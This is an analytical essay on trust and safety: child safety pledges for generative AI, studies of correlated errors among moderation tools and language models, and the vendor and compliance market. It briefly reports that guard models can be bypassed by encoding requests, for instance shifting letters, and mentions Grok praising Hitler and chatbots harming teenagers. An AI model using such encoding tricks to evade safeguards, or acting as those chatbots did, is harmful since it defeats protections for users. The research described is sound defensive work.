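In April 2024 ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stability AI, agreed to Safety by Design, a set of child safety principles for generative AI. Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, organised the agreement with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology. Thorn also sells software for detecting abuse material, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking child safety seriously.

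Under the principles, companies developing a model should keep child abuse material out of the training data and repeatedly test whether the model can produce it. They should release the model only after checking it for child safety risks. After release, they should keep improving their safeguards and stop their services from helping people find tools made for abuse. The companies also agreed to publish their progress.

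The evidence that they kept these promises is patchy. Two of the smaller signatories, the model-sharing site Civitai and the visual effects company Metaphysic, reported through Thorn on their progress within months, but these were the companies' own accounts. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected abuse material in data it had collected for AI training the year before, and had removed them before training. Amazon evidently did check its data, as it had promised, but child safety officials complained that it gave no details of where the material came from, which limited what the police could do with its reports.

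Amazon's large number doesn't mean that its data was worse than other companies', because a company that checked less carefully would have reported less. The same problem affects red teaming, and the Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (July 2026) discusses it at length. The Tech Coalition is an alliance of more than 60 technology companies working against online child sexual abuse. Its guidance warns that finding more harmful outputs need not mean that a system is more dangerous, since the company may have tested more, tried new kinds of attack or become better at recognising failures. The guidance points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 in 10 million.

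Dividing by the number of attempts doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a company improves its model between two years, and also runs more tests and trains its reviewers to spot more failures:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that produce a harmful output | 1% | 0.6% |
| Harmful outputs | 100 | 120 |
| Share of those that reviewers notice | 50% | 90% |
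| Harmful outputs reported | 50 | 108 |
| Reported as a share of prompts | 0.5% | 0.54% |

The model has become much safer, but the reported number has more than doubled and the reported rate has risen slightly. Punishing the company for this would encourage other companies to look less hard.

The warning is correct, but the Tech Coalition's members could use it to explain away any bad result. The guidance partly guards against this by telling readers to treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support. A company could go further and run the same prompts on the old and new models with the same reviewers. In the example, the improved reviewers would clearly see the improvement, because they would find 90 harmful outputs from the old model in 10,000 prompts and 54 from the new one.

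Child safety testers generally may not try to produce child abuse material, because making or possessing it is a crime even for them. The Tech Coalition recommends testing with related content, behaviour and scenarios that are legal to examine, as substitutes. Legal experts and child safety specialists have to decide which substitutes are close enough to the real danger. If all the coalition's members use the same substitutes, they may all miss the same risks.

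The Tech Coalition can also alert companies to risks that many of them overlook. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov, who recruits members for the coalition, writes that the mistake founders of AI companies make most consistently is to assume that a product for adults carries no risk to children. An adult can use an image generator to make abuse material, or a chatbot to write messages for grooming a child on another service. Potapov sets out questions that would reveal this mistake, and companies that aren't ready to join the coalition can get some of its guidance free.

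Members also warn one another about suspected abusers through a programme called Lantern. Potapov says it has handled more than two million signals and supported over 350,000 enforcement actions. Like the number of hashes in the terrorism database, these figures measure activity and don't show how often the companies acted against the right person. Potapov tells prospective members that the Tech Coalition is "not here to audit your platform" and that its working groups let them talk without public scrutiny. This privacy probably makes companies more willing to admit failures to one another, but it also leaves parents and regulators dependent on what each company chooses to publish.

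## What tests of moderation tools show about shared errors

Most of what companies tell one another is private, but anyone can send the same sentence to several moderation tools and compare the results. Researchers have done this with millions of sentences. Some found that the tools disagree much more than a customer might expect. Others found that AI models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. Most of the moderation tests used hate speech in English, so they reveal little about self-harm, fraud or child safety.

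### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five services that other companies can use to screen text: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API, and Perspective, from Jigsaw, another part of Google's parent company. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services about five million queries, using four collections of text already labelled as hateful or harmless, in roughly equal amounts.

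The table gives results for two of the collections. The comments in Civil Comments are fairly long, and their abuse is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implicit hate, which belittles a group through stereotypes or irony, often without slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | Bias corpus: harmless text flagged | Bias corpus: hate missed |
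|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

The five tools' error rates differed widely. Google's service flagged more than half of the harmless comments in the Civil Comments dataset, while Perspective, which has the same corporate parent, flagged 3%. But all five missed more implicit hate than explicit hate. They also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, in which someone repeats a hateful phrase to challenge it.

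Hartmann and colleagues traced part of the problem to words for groups of people. They estimated how much each word added to a service's score and found that the services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, but only half of the 400 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185.

Some of the errors come from the cut-off score above which a tool flags a statement. On a third collection, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Yet when a hateful and a harmless statement were paired at random, it gave the hateful one the higher score about 83% of the time. A customer who lowered the cut-off would catch much more hate but would also get more false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues want the providers to give better guidance on this setting. If many small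 companies keep the same suggested cut-off, they will all miss the posts that score just below it.

These figures can't show whether the five services failed on the same posts. If their errors were independent, all five would miss about 0.7% of the hateful posts in the bias corpus (0.251 × 0.224 × 0.420 × 0.534 × 0.550). The real share could be anything from zero to 22.4%, because Google's service missed only 22.4% of those posts, the fewest of the five. The homogenization ratio is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected from independent errors, so it could be anywhere between 0 and 32.

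### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

For *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes built their own test sentences so that they could change one part at a time. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added one of 55 abusive descriptions, usually followed by a call for exclusion or violence. They also wrote positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms. They tested seven systems, which were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral (a French AI developer), Perspective, and four general-purpose models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

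Each of the seven systems scored sentences from 0 to 1. Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, while Perspective gave them 0.51. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation between the systems' average scores was more than 0.2, which is large for that scale.

But scores can exaggerate disagreement. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. Fasching and Lelkes worked out that Mistral's service flags sentences that score above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40, so OpenAI's would have flagged many of these sentences too. A customer who receives only a yes or no would see a smaller difference than the averages suggest.

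The disagreement about praise is harder to dismiss. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. When a sentence called people great but referred to them by an anti-Black slur, Claude scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. Some of these differences aren't errors, because one company may want to remove every use of a slur while another may care about what the sentence asserts. The results are therefore evidence that the developers had not settled on one norm.

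The systems agreed most closely on the most severe slurs. They gave higher and more consistent scores to hatred based on race, gender or sexual orientation than to hatred based on education or class. This fits the usual list of protected characteristics, which the developers could have learned from the law, platform rules or the same labelled data. Someone who thinks contempt for poor people is as harmful as contempt for a religion would call this a shared blind spot, unlike someone who accepts the usual definition of hate speech.

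### Choosing the same wrong answer

Most evidence that AI models make the same mistakes comes from tests unrelated to moderation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

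When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% for guessing. Sharing a developer raised the match rate by about two to seven percentage points, depending on the leaderboard, and sharing a base architecture raised it by nearly eight. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

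One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The models might share an undisclosed component. If so, a customer who bought from both companies to get a second opinion could get the same wrong answer from each.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate CVs in a simulated job market in which every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If all firms used one model for the same job, three quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms made independent choices, only about 0.3% would get none (0.75 to the twentieth power). When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left far more than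 independent choices would. The same might hold for legitimate questions that chatbots refuse, though the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

Shared errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A developer that grades its safety tests with a language model could miss failures in the same way.

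### Hard questions or shared faults

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that shared errors in the leaderboard data may reflect the difficulty of the questions, just as two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. Garg had worked on the earlier study, so he is partly questioning his own result.

Researchers used a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. They rated every answer option separately to account for especially tempting wrong answers as well. Then they checked whether the AI models agreed more than these ratings predicted. The excess agreement mostly shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

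A second experiment by Jo and colleagues weakens this apparently strong case against monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models seemed almost independent. The method had no other developers' models to compare them with, so it treated every question they all failed as hard. As the researchers added models from other developers, the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared.

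Jo and colleagues found groups of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers hundreds of open models, that tended to get the same things right and wrong. The groups matched who had made the models and what they were built from, not subjects such as mathematics. The researchers conclude that some monoculture exists there, but they could not determine whether it exists on Helm, which has less variety. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence, so a researcher has to justify the choice of baseline on other grounds.

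If all moderation tools have learned the same mistaken criteria for identifying threats, they will all fail on the same posts. An analyst who has only the tools' answers may conclude that those posts are hard to classify. To find the mistake, the analyst would need a tool built differently or the judgement of people who know the subject.

### A ratio for four models

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides enough data to calculate a homogenization ratio. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) on the 3,728 short English texts in HateCheck, a public test of hate speech detection. Their error rates, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, were about 3.4%, 3.5%, 4.1% and 4.7%. All four models were wrong on the same 26 texts.

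- Observed joint failures: 26 ÷ 3,728 = 0.70%
- Expected if independent: 0.034 × 0.035 × 0.041 × 0.047 = 0.00023%
- Homogenization ratio: 0.70 ÷ 0.00023, or about 3,000

This is only approximate, because HateCheck contains more hateful texts than harmless ones and the published averages weight the two equally. A more important problem is that some of HateCheck's 29 kinds of test are much harder than others. If one kind had 40 texts and each model got half of them wrong, all four would be wrong on 2.5 of them by chance. Wang and Song accounted for this in every kind of test and expected about 2.7 joint failures in total. Their ratio is 9.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7 to 15.8.

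One reasonable change to the baseline thus lowers the ratio from about 3,000 to 9.5. The ratio is still well above 1, so the models shared more errors than the difficulty of each kind of test explains. Anyone who quotes such a ratio should also give the baseline.

The 26 texts are less alarming than they may sound because 24 of them abuse an individual or someone outside the protected groups, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these 24 as not hateful because its definition requires a protected group. The models all called them hate speech, and a platform that also bans harassment would probably want them removed anyway. The four developers' models share a broader definition than HateCheck's, and that definition may match how most people use the word "hateful".

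Wang and Song gave the same models film reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. All four models were wrong on 170 of about 4,880 reviews, compared with 0.14 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the 170 had been edited from negative to positive but kept traces of sarcasm. A trust and safety supplier is very unlikely to have caused errors about films, so models can evidently make the same errors without one.

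### Why both findings can be true

Disagreement and shared failure are about different cases. Suppose two pairs of filters each check 1,000 harmful posts:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| First filter misses | 100 | 100 |
| Second filter misses | 400 | 100 |
| Both miss | 80 | 10 |
| The filters disagree on | 340 | 180 |
| Both would miss by chance | 40 | 10 |
| Homogenization ratio | 2 | 1 |

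The filters in pair A disagree almost twice as often as those in the other pair, yet they share eight times as many failures and have the higher ratio. They disagree mostly because the second filter is far more lenient. A customer who chose pair A for its apparent variety would get much less protection from the second filter than expected.

Real tools differ in the same way. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, flagged 85% of harmless content on average and missed 8% of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B, another open model, flagged 10% of harmless content and missed 54% of harmful content. The two must disagree about most harmless content, but these averages don't show how many harmful items both models missed. OLMo could have missed every harmful item that Llama missed.

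*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models, which screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, and found that their balance of false alarms and misses varied widely. An attacker could still weaken even leading models by encoding a request, for instance by shifting each letter along the alphabet. Differences between the tools on average therefore offer little protection against someone who knows a trick that works on many of them.

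The four models that Wang and Song tested also show both patterns. All four made the same 26 errors, but they differed sharply in how well they detected hatred towards women. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but classified the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. When sentences were identical except for the group named, Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for other groups. DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher, while MiniMax missed only two such statements about women. A company using Hy4 could therefore have caught many of the statements about women that Hy4 missed if it had added MiniMax, but this would not have corrected the 26 shared errors.

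Medical models have shown a similar problem. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that when groups of three models made high-risk errors, all three often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement between tools is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless someone has checked that they tend to fail on different cases.

### A model that reads the customer's policy

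OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a version of gpt-oss, its general open model, further trained to apply whatever written policy a company gives it. Part of its appeal is that companies with different policies might avoid sharing its errors. But a company can't change how the model interprets a policy as easily as it can edit the policy, so companies could still share errors of interpretation.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. These scores are lower than accuracy on a single policy would be, because each model received several policies at once and a text counted as correct only if the model's label matched the reference label under every one. If errors were independent, a score of about 46% would correspond to 92.6%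 accuracy on each of ten policies, or about 86% on each of five. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot convert the result into an accuracy for a single policy.

On the same test, the larger gpt-oss model scored 32.5% before the extra training, and Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%. The differences were small on two public datasets, and GPT-5 did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard on one of them. OpenAI says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to send to Safety Reasoner. A company that copied this arrangement would also need to worry about what the first classifier misses.

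None of these figures shows whether a customer's policy overrides what the model has already learned. Wang and Song came close to testing this when they repeated the test on their four models with HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, in the prompt. Hy4's extra misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, changes too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek still classified a threat to murder "that woman" as not targeting her as a member of a protected group, but labeled the same threat hate speech for all six other groups.

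The definition did clearly affect judgments about immigrants, whom it leaves out. Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, and gave the absence of immigrants from the list as the reason. So a model may ignore part of a written policy but still strictly apply an omission in it. The ready-made policies for teenagers that OpenAI published for gpt-oss-safeguard could pass on any omissions to every company that installs them unchanged. Wang and Song did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which was specially trained to follow policies and may do better.

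Other tests confirm that the written rule matters. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that adding a definition reduced false alarms, though its three models still had the most trouble with counter-speech. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), all the models over-flagged under one criterion, apparently because they reacted to alarming words. In one dataset, they mostly missed harmful comments when the criterion depended on intent or practical help with harm. Changing the policy can therefore change which errors companies share without making their errors more independent.

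The hackathon team that ran gpt-oss-safeguard without a policy asked it whether controversial statements were "good". Any preferences such a test reveals are in the model every customer uses, but Chang and colleagues give no results. The model's written reasoning may help customers notice a bias, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy.

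### Languages other than English

Another hackathon team tested models with policies or prompts in other languages, with humanitarian aid in mind. Chang and colleagues report no results for that project either, only that it raised questions about the languages in the training data.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general knowledge questions in a chat, which it wasn't made for. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger version answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria. The ordinary gpt-oss model scored 85.9% and 62.4%. So the model was already weak in Yoruba before the safety training, and other products built on gpt-oss may well inherit that weakness. A model that understands less Yoruba will probably also judge Yoruba posts less well, although the test doesn't measure that.

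Earlier studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed often found that moderation tools did worse outside English, including in Hindi and Arabic. Lower accuracy alone does not show that the tools fail on the same posts. To test that, someone would have to run several tools on one labelled collection in the language and count the posts that all of them got wrong, as Wang and Song did in English.

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system that tries to prevent shared errors by combining the votes of models trained on different parts of a task. It came first in all four parts of a competition to detect harmful German-language tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Some models were trained on all four kinds of harm, others on only one, and for two kinds a third group was trained only to tell the harmful categories apart. The result suggests that a single team can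 create useful variety without buying from several companies. The models were still trained on labels for the same competition, so a mistake in those labels could cause errors in all of them.

### Shared components and the missing evidence on vendors

Bommasani and colleagues studied shared components with vendors in mind, since a few firms supplied hiring software to hundreds of employers, but their experiments varied training data and underlying models. Sharing a model had mixed effects, which depended partly on how developers adapted it. Systems failed together more when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the model. A vendor that customises only the last step for each client may therefore leave its clients with more errors in common than one that retrains the model.

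Guard models often draw on the same models or risk categories. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first Llama Guard on its Llama 2 model, and the developers of Aegis-Guard then built theirs on Llama Guard. The second version of Llama Guard uses categories aligned with those of MLCommons, the benchmark consortium. Another classifier, HarmBench-Llama, was trained on labels from GPT-4. Two companies that choose different products may therefore still depend on the same Meta model or the same categories. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate the variety in a system.

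No study seems to have linked shared errors to a shared trust and safety vendor or consultant. Researchers have compared models with the same developer, architecture or training data, because that information is often available. They don't know which developers hired the same firm to label examples, attack their models or write their policies. If two models both misread counter-speech, the error might come from a common contractor, a public dataset or ordinary usage on the internet.

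The obvious test would be to repeat the analysis by Kim and colleagues, also recording whether each pair of models came from developers with a supplier in common. But ten developers make only 45 pairs, and even having the same developer raised agreement by just a few points, so the effect of a shared supplier could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. A narrower test would have a better chance of detecting an effect. If a vendor had tested several developers' models for romance scams, a researcher could compare the models' errors on scams before and after the vendor's work, using a subject the vendor had not worked on as a control.

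Vendors could run a better experiment, since they know who their clients are. When a vendor revises a category, it could give the new version to half its clients, chosen at random, a month before the rest. If the clients who received it first began making the same new errors, or stopped making the same old ones, the revised category would be the likely cause.

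## What market surveys and legal studies show about what buyers pay for

Vendors have little reason to run an experiment like that unless customers choose them by how well their methods work. Some customers want fewer people harmed on their service, while others mainly want records that will satisfy a regulator or an advertiser. One purchase can serve both purposes, but if customers spend most of their money on records, vendors will compete to produce them. A method could then spread to many companies without anyone checking whether it protects users.

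### Surveys by firms that sell advice

The most detailed survey of buyers is *Technology and Trust and Safety* (2024), which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte. Deloitte identified 74 suitable companies and interviewed trust and safety leaders at 26. Counting outsourced moderators, six of the 26 had more than 5,000 people in trust and safety, six had 200 to 5,000, and 14 had fewer than 200.

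Of the 26 leaders, 88% said their company would invest in new safety technology within a year. Two of the main priorities were protecting children and catching abuse before users see it, so many of these companies apparently meant to pay for safety. But nearly all the leaders found it hard to show that their work earned a financial return. One complained that the company saw trust and safety as a cost centre that "must be as efficient as possible", with no attention to quality. A manager can't easily count the users who stayed because nobody defrauded them, but a lawyer can look up the maximum fine for breaking a reporting rule. Companies may therefore put paperwork first in their budgets, even where staff care more about protection.

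Deloitte also asked companies how much of each kind of work they would outsource, on a scale from 1 (none of it) to 5 (all of it). The category that includes content moderation scored highest, but averaged only 2.67. Data, compliance and privacy scored lowest. That doesn't necessarily mean buyers don't want to pay for proof of compliance, because the category also includes answering police requests and giving users copies of their data. A vendor would need sensitive records for that work, and a company that refused to share them could still hire someone to write its annual report.

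The government wanted the survey to help British vendors sell their products, and Deloitte asked the leaders it surveyed whether they would like a newsletter about them. According to the opening pages, 58% of small companies work with outside providers on their tools. That is about eight of 14 companies, so one different answer would have moved the figure by seven percentage points. Five of the six large companies preferred to build their own tools, a finding that is easier to trust because it was unwelcome to the sponsor.

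According to Bernard, Duco's 2024 market report was funded by a philanthropic fund whose supporters seem to include Google and Discord. The fund paid Duco, a consultancy that connects clients with experts, to make the case for investing in vendors. The report estimates what platforms spend on vendors now and what they could spend, and readers can change the assumptions in a spreadsheet. The experts Duco consulted disagreed about how much future software spending would go to vendors rather than stay in-house, and the size of the market depends heavily on that share.

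Bernard, who has also written for a vendor, notes that Duco gives little space to the risks for investors. Duco does mention that the technology giants control much of the spending and tend to keep work in-house. According to DSIT's figures, large companies spent at least $100 million a year on trust and safety, while most of the others spent $1 million to $5 million. Bernard adds a risk that Duco left out. Several large platforms cut their safety work without always damaging their standing, and if other companies conclude that they can do the same, demand will fall for anything the law does not require.

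In the newest survey, PwC's from July 2026, respondents ranked better detection and faster response times as their top priorities for spending on moderation, and 85% of those in the United States thought new technologies and harms were appearing faster than organisations could respond. PwC does not give the number of respondents. It warns that companies may get stuck with old ways of working if they delay building specialised capabilities, which is the kind of problem companies hire PwC to address.

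These surveys provide little evidence about whether a few vendors dominate. DSIT repeats an estimate that British firms hold 25% of the world market in "safety tech", but Bernard points out that this term also covers products for schools, parents and the police. Only 15% of the leaders Deloitte interviewed used a British vendor, though most worked outside Britain. Mergers have removed some choices. ActiveFence bought Spectrum Labs in 2023 (Whitelaw, 2023, *UK safety bill "not technically feasible", ActiveFence acquires rival and familiar faces*), so customers could no longer use one as an alternative to the other.

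### Why changing vendors is expensive

A small platform may start with one tool for one task. In 2023 ActiveFence had a free version for such customers. Over time, staff write their rules in the vendor's format and moderators learn its screens. Appeals software looks up the original decisions in the vendor's database, which is also used for the annual report to regulators. Shulruff and colleagues call these tools infrastructure because so much other work comes to depend on them.

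A platform that changes vendors has to rebuild its rules, convert its records and retrain its moderators. It also has to keep the old records accessible, since the Digital Services Act generally gives users at least six months to challenge a decision. Suppose the platform pays $200,000 a year, a rival offers an equally good system for $150,000, and the move would cost $175,000. The platform would need three and a half years to recover the cost, and many managers would stay with their current vendor.

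The cost of leaving may also lead a client to tolerate a vendor's mistakes, such as a self-harm category that wrongly covers memoirs of recovery and that the vendor won't change. Other clients will face much the same choice, so lock-in could let a shared error persist after several of them have noticed it.

Shulruff and colleagues warn that companies can get stuck with a vendor, but they do not measure how many are. Large customers can probably leave. A vice-president at a big games platform told Deloitte that a mature company is better able to build its own tools. Regulation may also make leaving easier, because every platform has to send its moderation records to the European Union in the same format. Bernard expected standardisation and better AI to make vendors' products cheaper and more alike. A rule written in plain language for a language model is also easier to move to another vendor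 than a custom classifier.

A company can also get stuck with poor tools it built itself. Many platforms neglected their in-house review tools for years, leaving moderators with screens that looked outdated and often failed. According to Shulruff and colleagues, vendors offer more reliable tools, with features to protect moderators' wellbeing. For a team with poor in-house tools, the risk of being locked in to a vendor may be worth taking.

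### What the Digital Services Act led platforms to buy

In 2023 vendors expected the Digital Services Act to bring them customers, and several promised software that would comply with it from the first day. Founders of these companies later told Lucas Wright, one of Shulruff's co-authors, that the law had brought in fewer new customers than many expected. Most small and medium-sized platforms had little reason to replace their systems. They wanted to file the right documents on time, so they mainly looked for independent consultants, policy advice and audits from accounting firms.

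Hiring a consultant instead of buying software was a sensible response to a law that is mostly about procedure. A platform with 100 employees that already removes illegal posts now has to explain each removal to the user, handle complaints in a set way and publish a report. A consultant can spend a few weeks comparing these duties with what the staff already do and then draft the missing documents. New software would cost more and disrupt everyone's work, and the platform would still need someone to interpret the law.

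The founders can speak reliably about what they failed to sell, but they know less about what platforms bought instead. What platforms buy may also have changed since Shulruff and colleagues wrote in July 2025, when the European Commission had not yet issued a substantial fine. That December, it fined X €120 million over a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. None of these charges was about leaving harmful posts online.

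Some platforms did sign up with compliance vendors. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *Censorship Industry* (June 2026) reports that the French company Tremau lists Bluesky, Pinterest and Eventbrite among the businesses it has worked with, and claims to process more than a billion pieces of content a month. The foundation, an American campaign group that regards the Digital Services Act as a threat to free speech, treats Tremau's success as a warning, but concedes that there is no public evidence of how these platforms use Tremau's tools. Tremau also sells advice, so the list doesn't show how many of them bought software.

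If most smaller platforms hired advisers and kept their old tools, the law may have standardized their documents more than their moderation. Two platforms could file nearly identical risk assessments from the same consultant while their classifiers still missed different posts.

### Who gains from stricter rules

Shulruff and colleagues point out that vendors have a vested interest in stricter rules, because each new duty to detect, prevent or document something gives them another service to sell. Jeff Lazarus, one of Shulruff's two co-authors, works at Meta, which has to pay for compliance, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

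Suppliers want different rules. A software company gains when platforms must record every decision, a consultant gains from a vague duty that needs interpreting, and a company that checks ages gains from age limits. A law based only on how much harm platforms' users suffered would reward suppliers only if their products reduced that harm, but nobody has agreed on how to measure it.

Governments have also encouraged the business. Britain funded its safety technology industry as part of its policy on online harm, and Bernard reports that sceptics suspected parts of the Online Safety Act were designed to send the industry customers. The Foundation for Freedom Online stresses that Tremau's chief executive, Louis-Victor de Franssu, worked on online regulation for the French government before he founded the company. People who understand a complicated law often go on to sell advice about it, so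 his career alone doesn't show that he shaped the law for profit.

Support for regulation is not purely commercial either. In about 2024, the Integrity Institute surveyed its members, who work or used to work in platform safety, and 84% said they wanted more regulation of social media. Many of them had nothing to sell, although a law that obliges companies to listen to safety staff would strengthen their position.

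### Protection and paperwork

Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety is narrowing from a broad effort to make online spaces healthy into a compliance function. They don't think the layoffs mean it is collapsing. They see the growth of vendors that sell compliance strategies as one sign of the narrowing. A compliance officer asks how to satisfy the law rather than how to make the platform safer, which is what a safety team should ask. They accept that the two questions can have the same answer, but they think the legal question invites creative lawyering.

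In *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, a podcast that Jackson (2025) hosted, Waldman described how this happens inside a company. A lawyer turns the law into a memo, a product manager turns the memo into a plan, and an engineer turns the plan into code. Each understands the job differently, so the meaning shifts as in a game of telephone. Suppose a law requires platforms to reduce risks to children. The lawyer might ask for a documented assessment, the manager might schedule a form, and the engineer might add a box to tick before launch. All three could complete their tasks without asking whether strangers should be able to message a 12-year-old.

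Dean Jackson asked why companies would stop at legal compliance instead of treating it as a minimum. Waldman answered that companies don't always do the minimum, and that sympathetic staff can achieve more if the organisation lets them. He worries that the work ends up in a single department, when safety also depends on product design and on people elsewhere in the company. This explains how a company could lose its broader safety work, but doesn't show that the loss is inevitable.

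In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, Keller (2024) presents some testimony that compliance displaces other work. A moderator at a smaller platform told her that the team now spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". Another said that even small experiments had to go through a slow internal process. These are only two people, but they describe a direct drawback of the law.

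Keller, a former Google lawyer, also considers how the procedures affect platforms' rules. When a platform removes a post in the EU, it has to send regulators a report with more than a dozen pieces of information and choose a reason from an official list. At the time she wrote, the list included gender-based violence but not violence based on sexual orientation. Staff could add an explanation, but using the official categories was quicker, and adopting them as the platform's own rules was quicker still. The database of these reports already held more than nine billion entries, none of which showed what the affected post had said.

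The largest platforms must also pay for annual audits, which Deloitte and Ernst & Young were among the first to carry out. One auditor told Keller that he would ask how the company had arrived at a rule and what data justified it, but not whether the rule was right. This keeps accountants from deciding what people may say, but a platform with a bad rule and a well-documented process could pass. Keller predicts that auditors and compliance vendors will make platforms more alike, leaving users with fewer real alternatives, but she has no measurements of this yet.

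She accepts that some standardisation is necessary for outsiders to check platforms' work. Her main fear is that companies will remove lawful speech to stay out of trouble, whereas Citron and Waldman fear that complete paperwork will hide continuing harm. A badly chosen measure could cause both problems. Some practitioners expect regulators to focus on how quickly platforms resolve complaints, because that is easy to measure. A moderator under such a target might delete a disputed joke in ten seconds and avoid a harassment case that needs an hour's investigation. The wish for faster responses in PwC's survey is therefore hard to interpret, because buyers may want speed for emergencies such as suicide threats or because it is easy to report.

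In his reply to Citron and Waldman, Jackson doubts that compliance is the main problem. He lists recent failures that had little to do with it: Mark Zuckerberg loosened Meta's rules on hate speech, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and teenagers confided in chatbots with tragic results. He blames companies' apparent lack of concern for the consequences, and thinks Citron and Waldman are slow to bring in politics. He credits public pressure on companies and the threat of regulation for many of the field's achievements.

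Some practitioners agree with him about the law. One at a large platform told Platformer that the Digital Services Act's compliance regime was far better than the alternative. Others said new laws had finally forced their companies to attend to child safety, and that the companies were now introducing age checks. Careful procedure also predates the Act. An article in Lawfare describes Twitter's staff agonising over whether each important decision was consistent with earlier ones.

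Jackson's examples are good evidence that compliance did not cause the worst recent failures, but weaker evidence of how compliance affects the remaining staff's daily work. Jeff Allen, the Integrity Institute's chief research officer, said on the podcast that Meta's layoffs seemed to have hit its user research teams especially hard. These teams asked people about their bad experiences on the service. As Citron and Waldman would predict, a company that keeps only what the law demands would have little reason to keep such teams. But a company that had stopped caring about the answers would also cut them.

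### What an outside vendor cannot change

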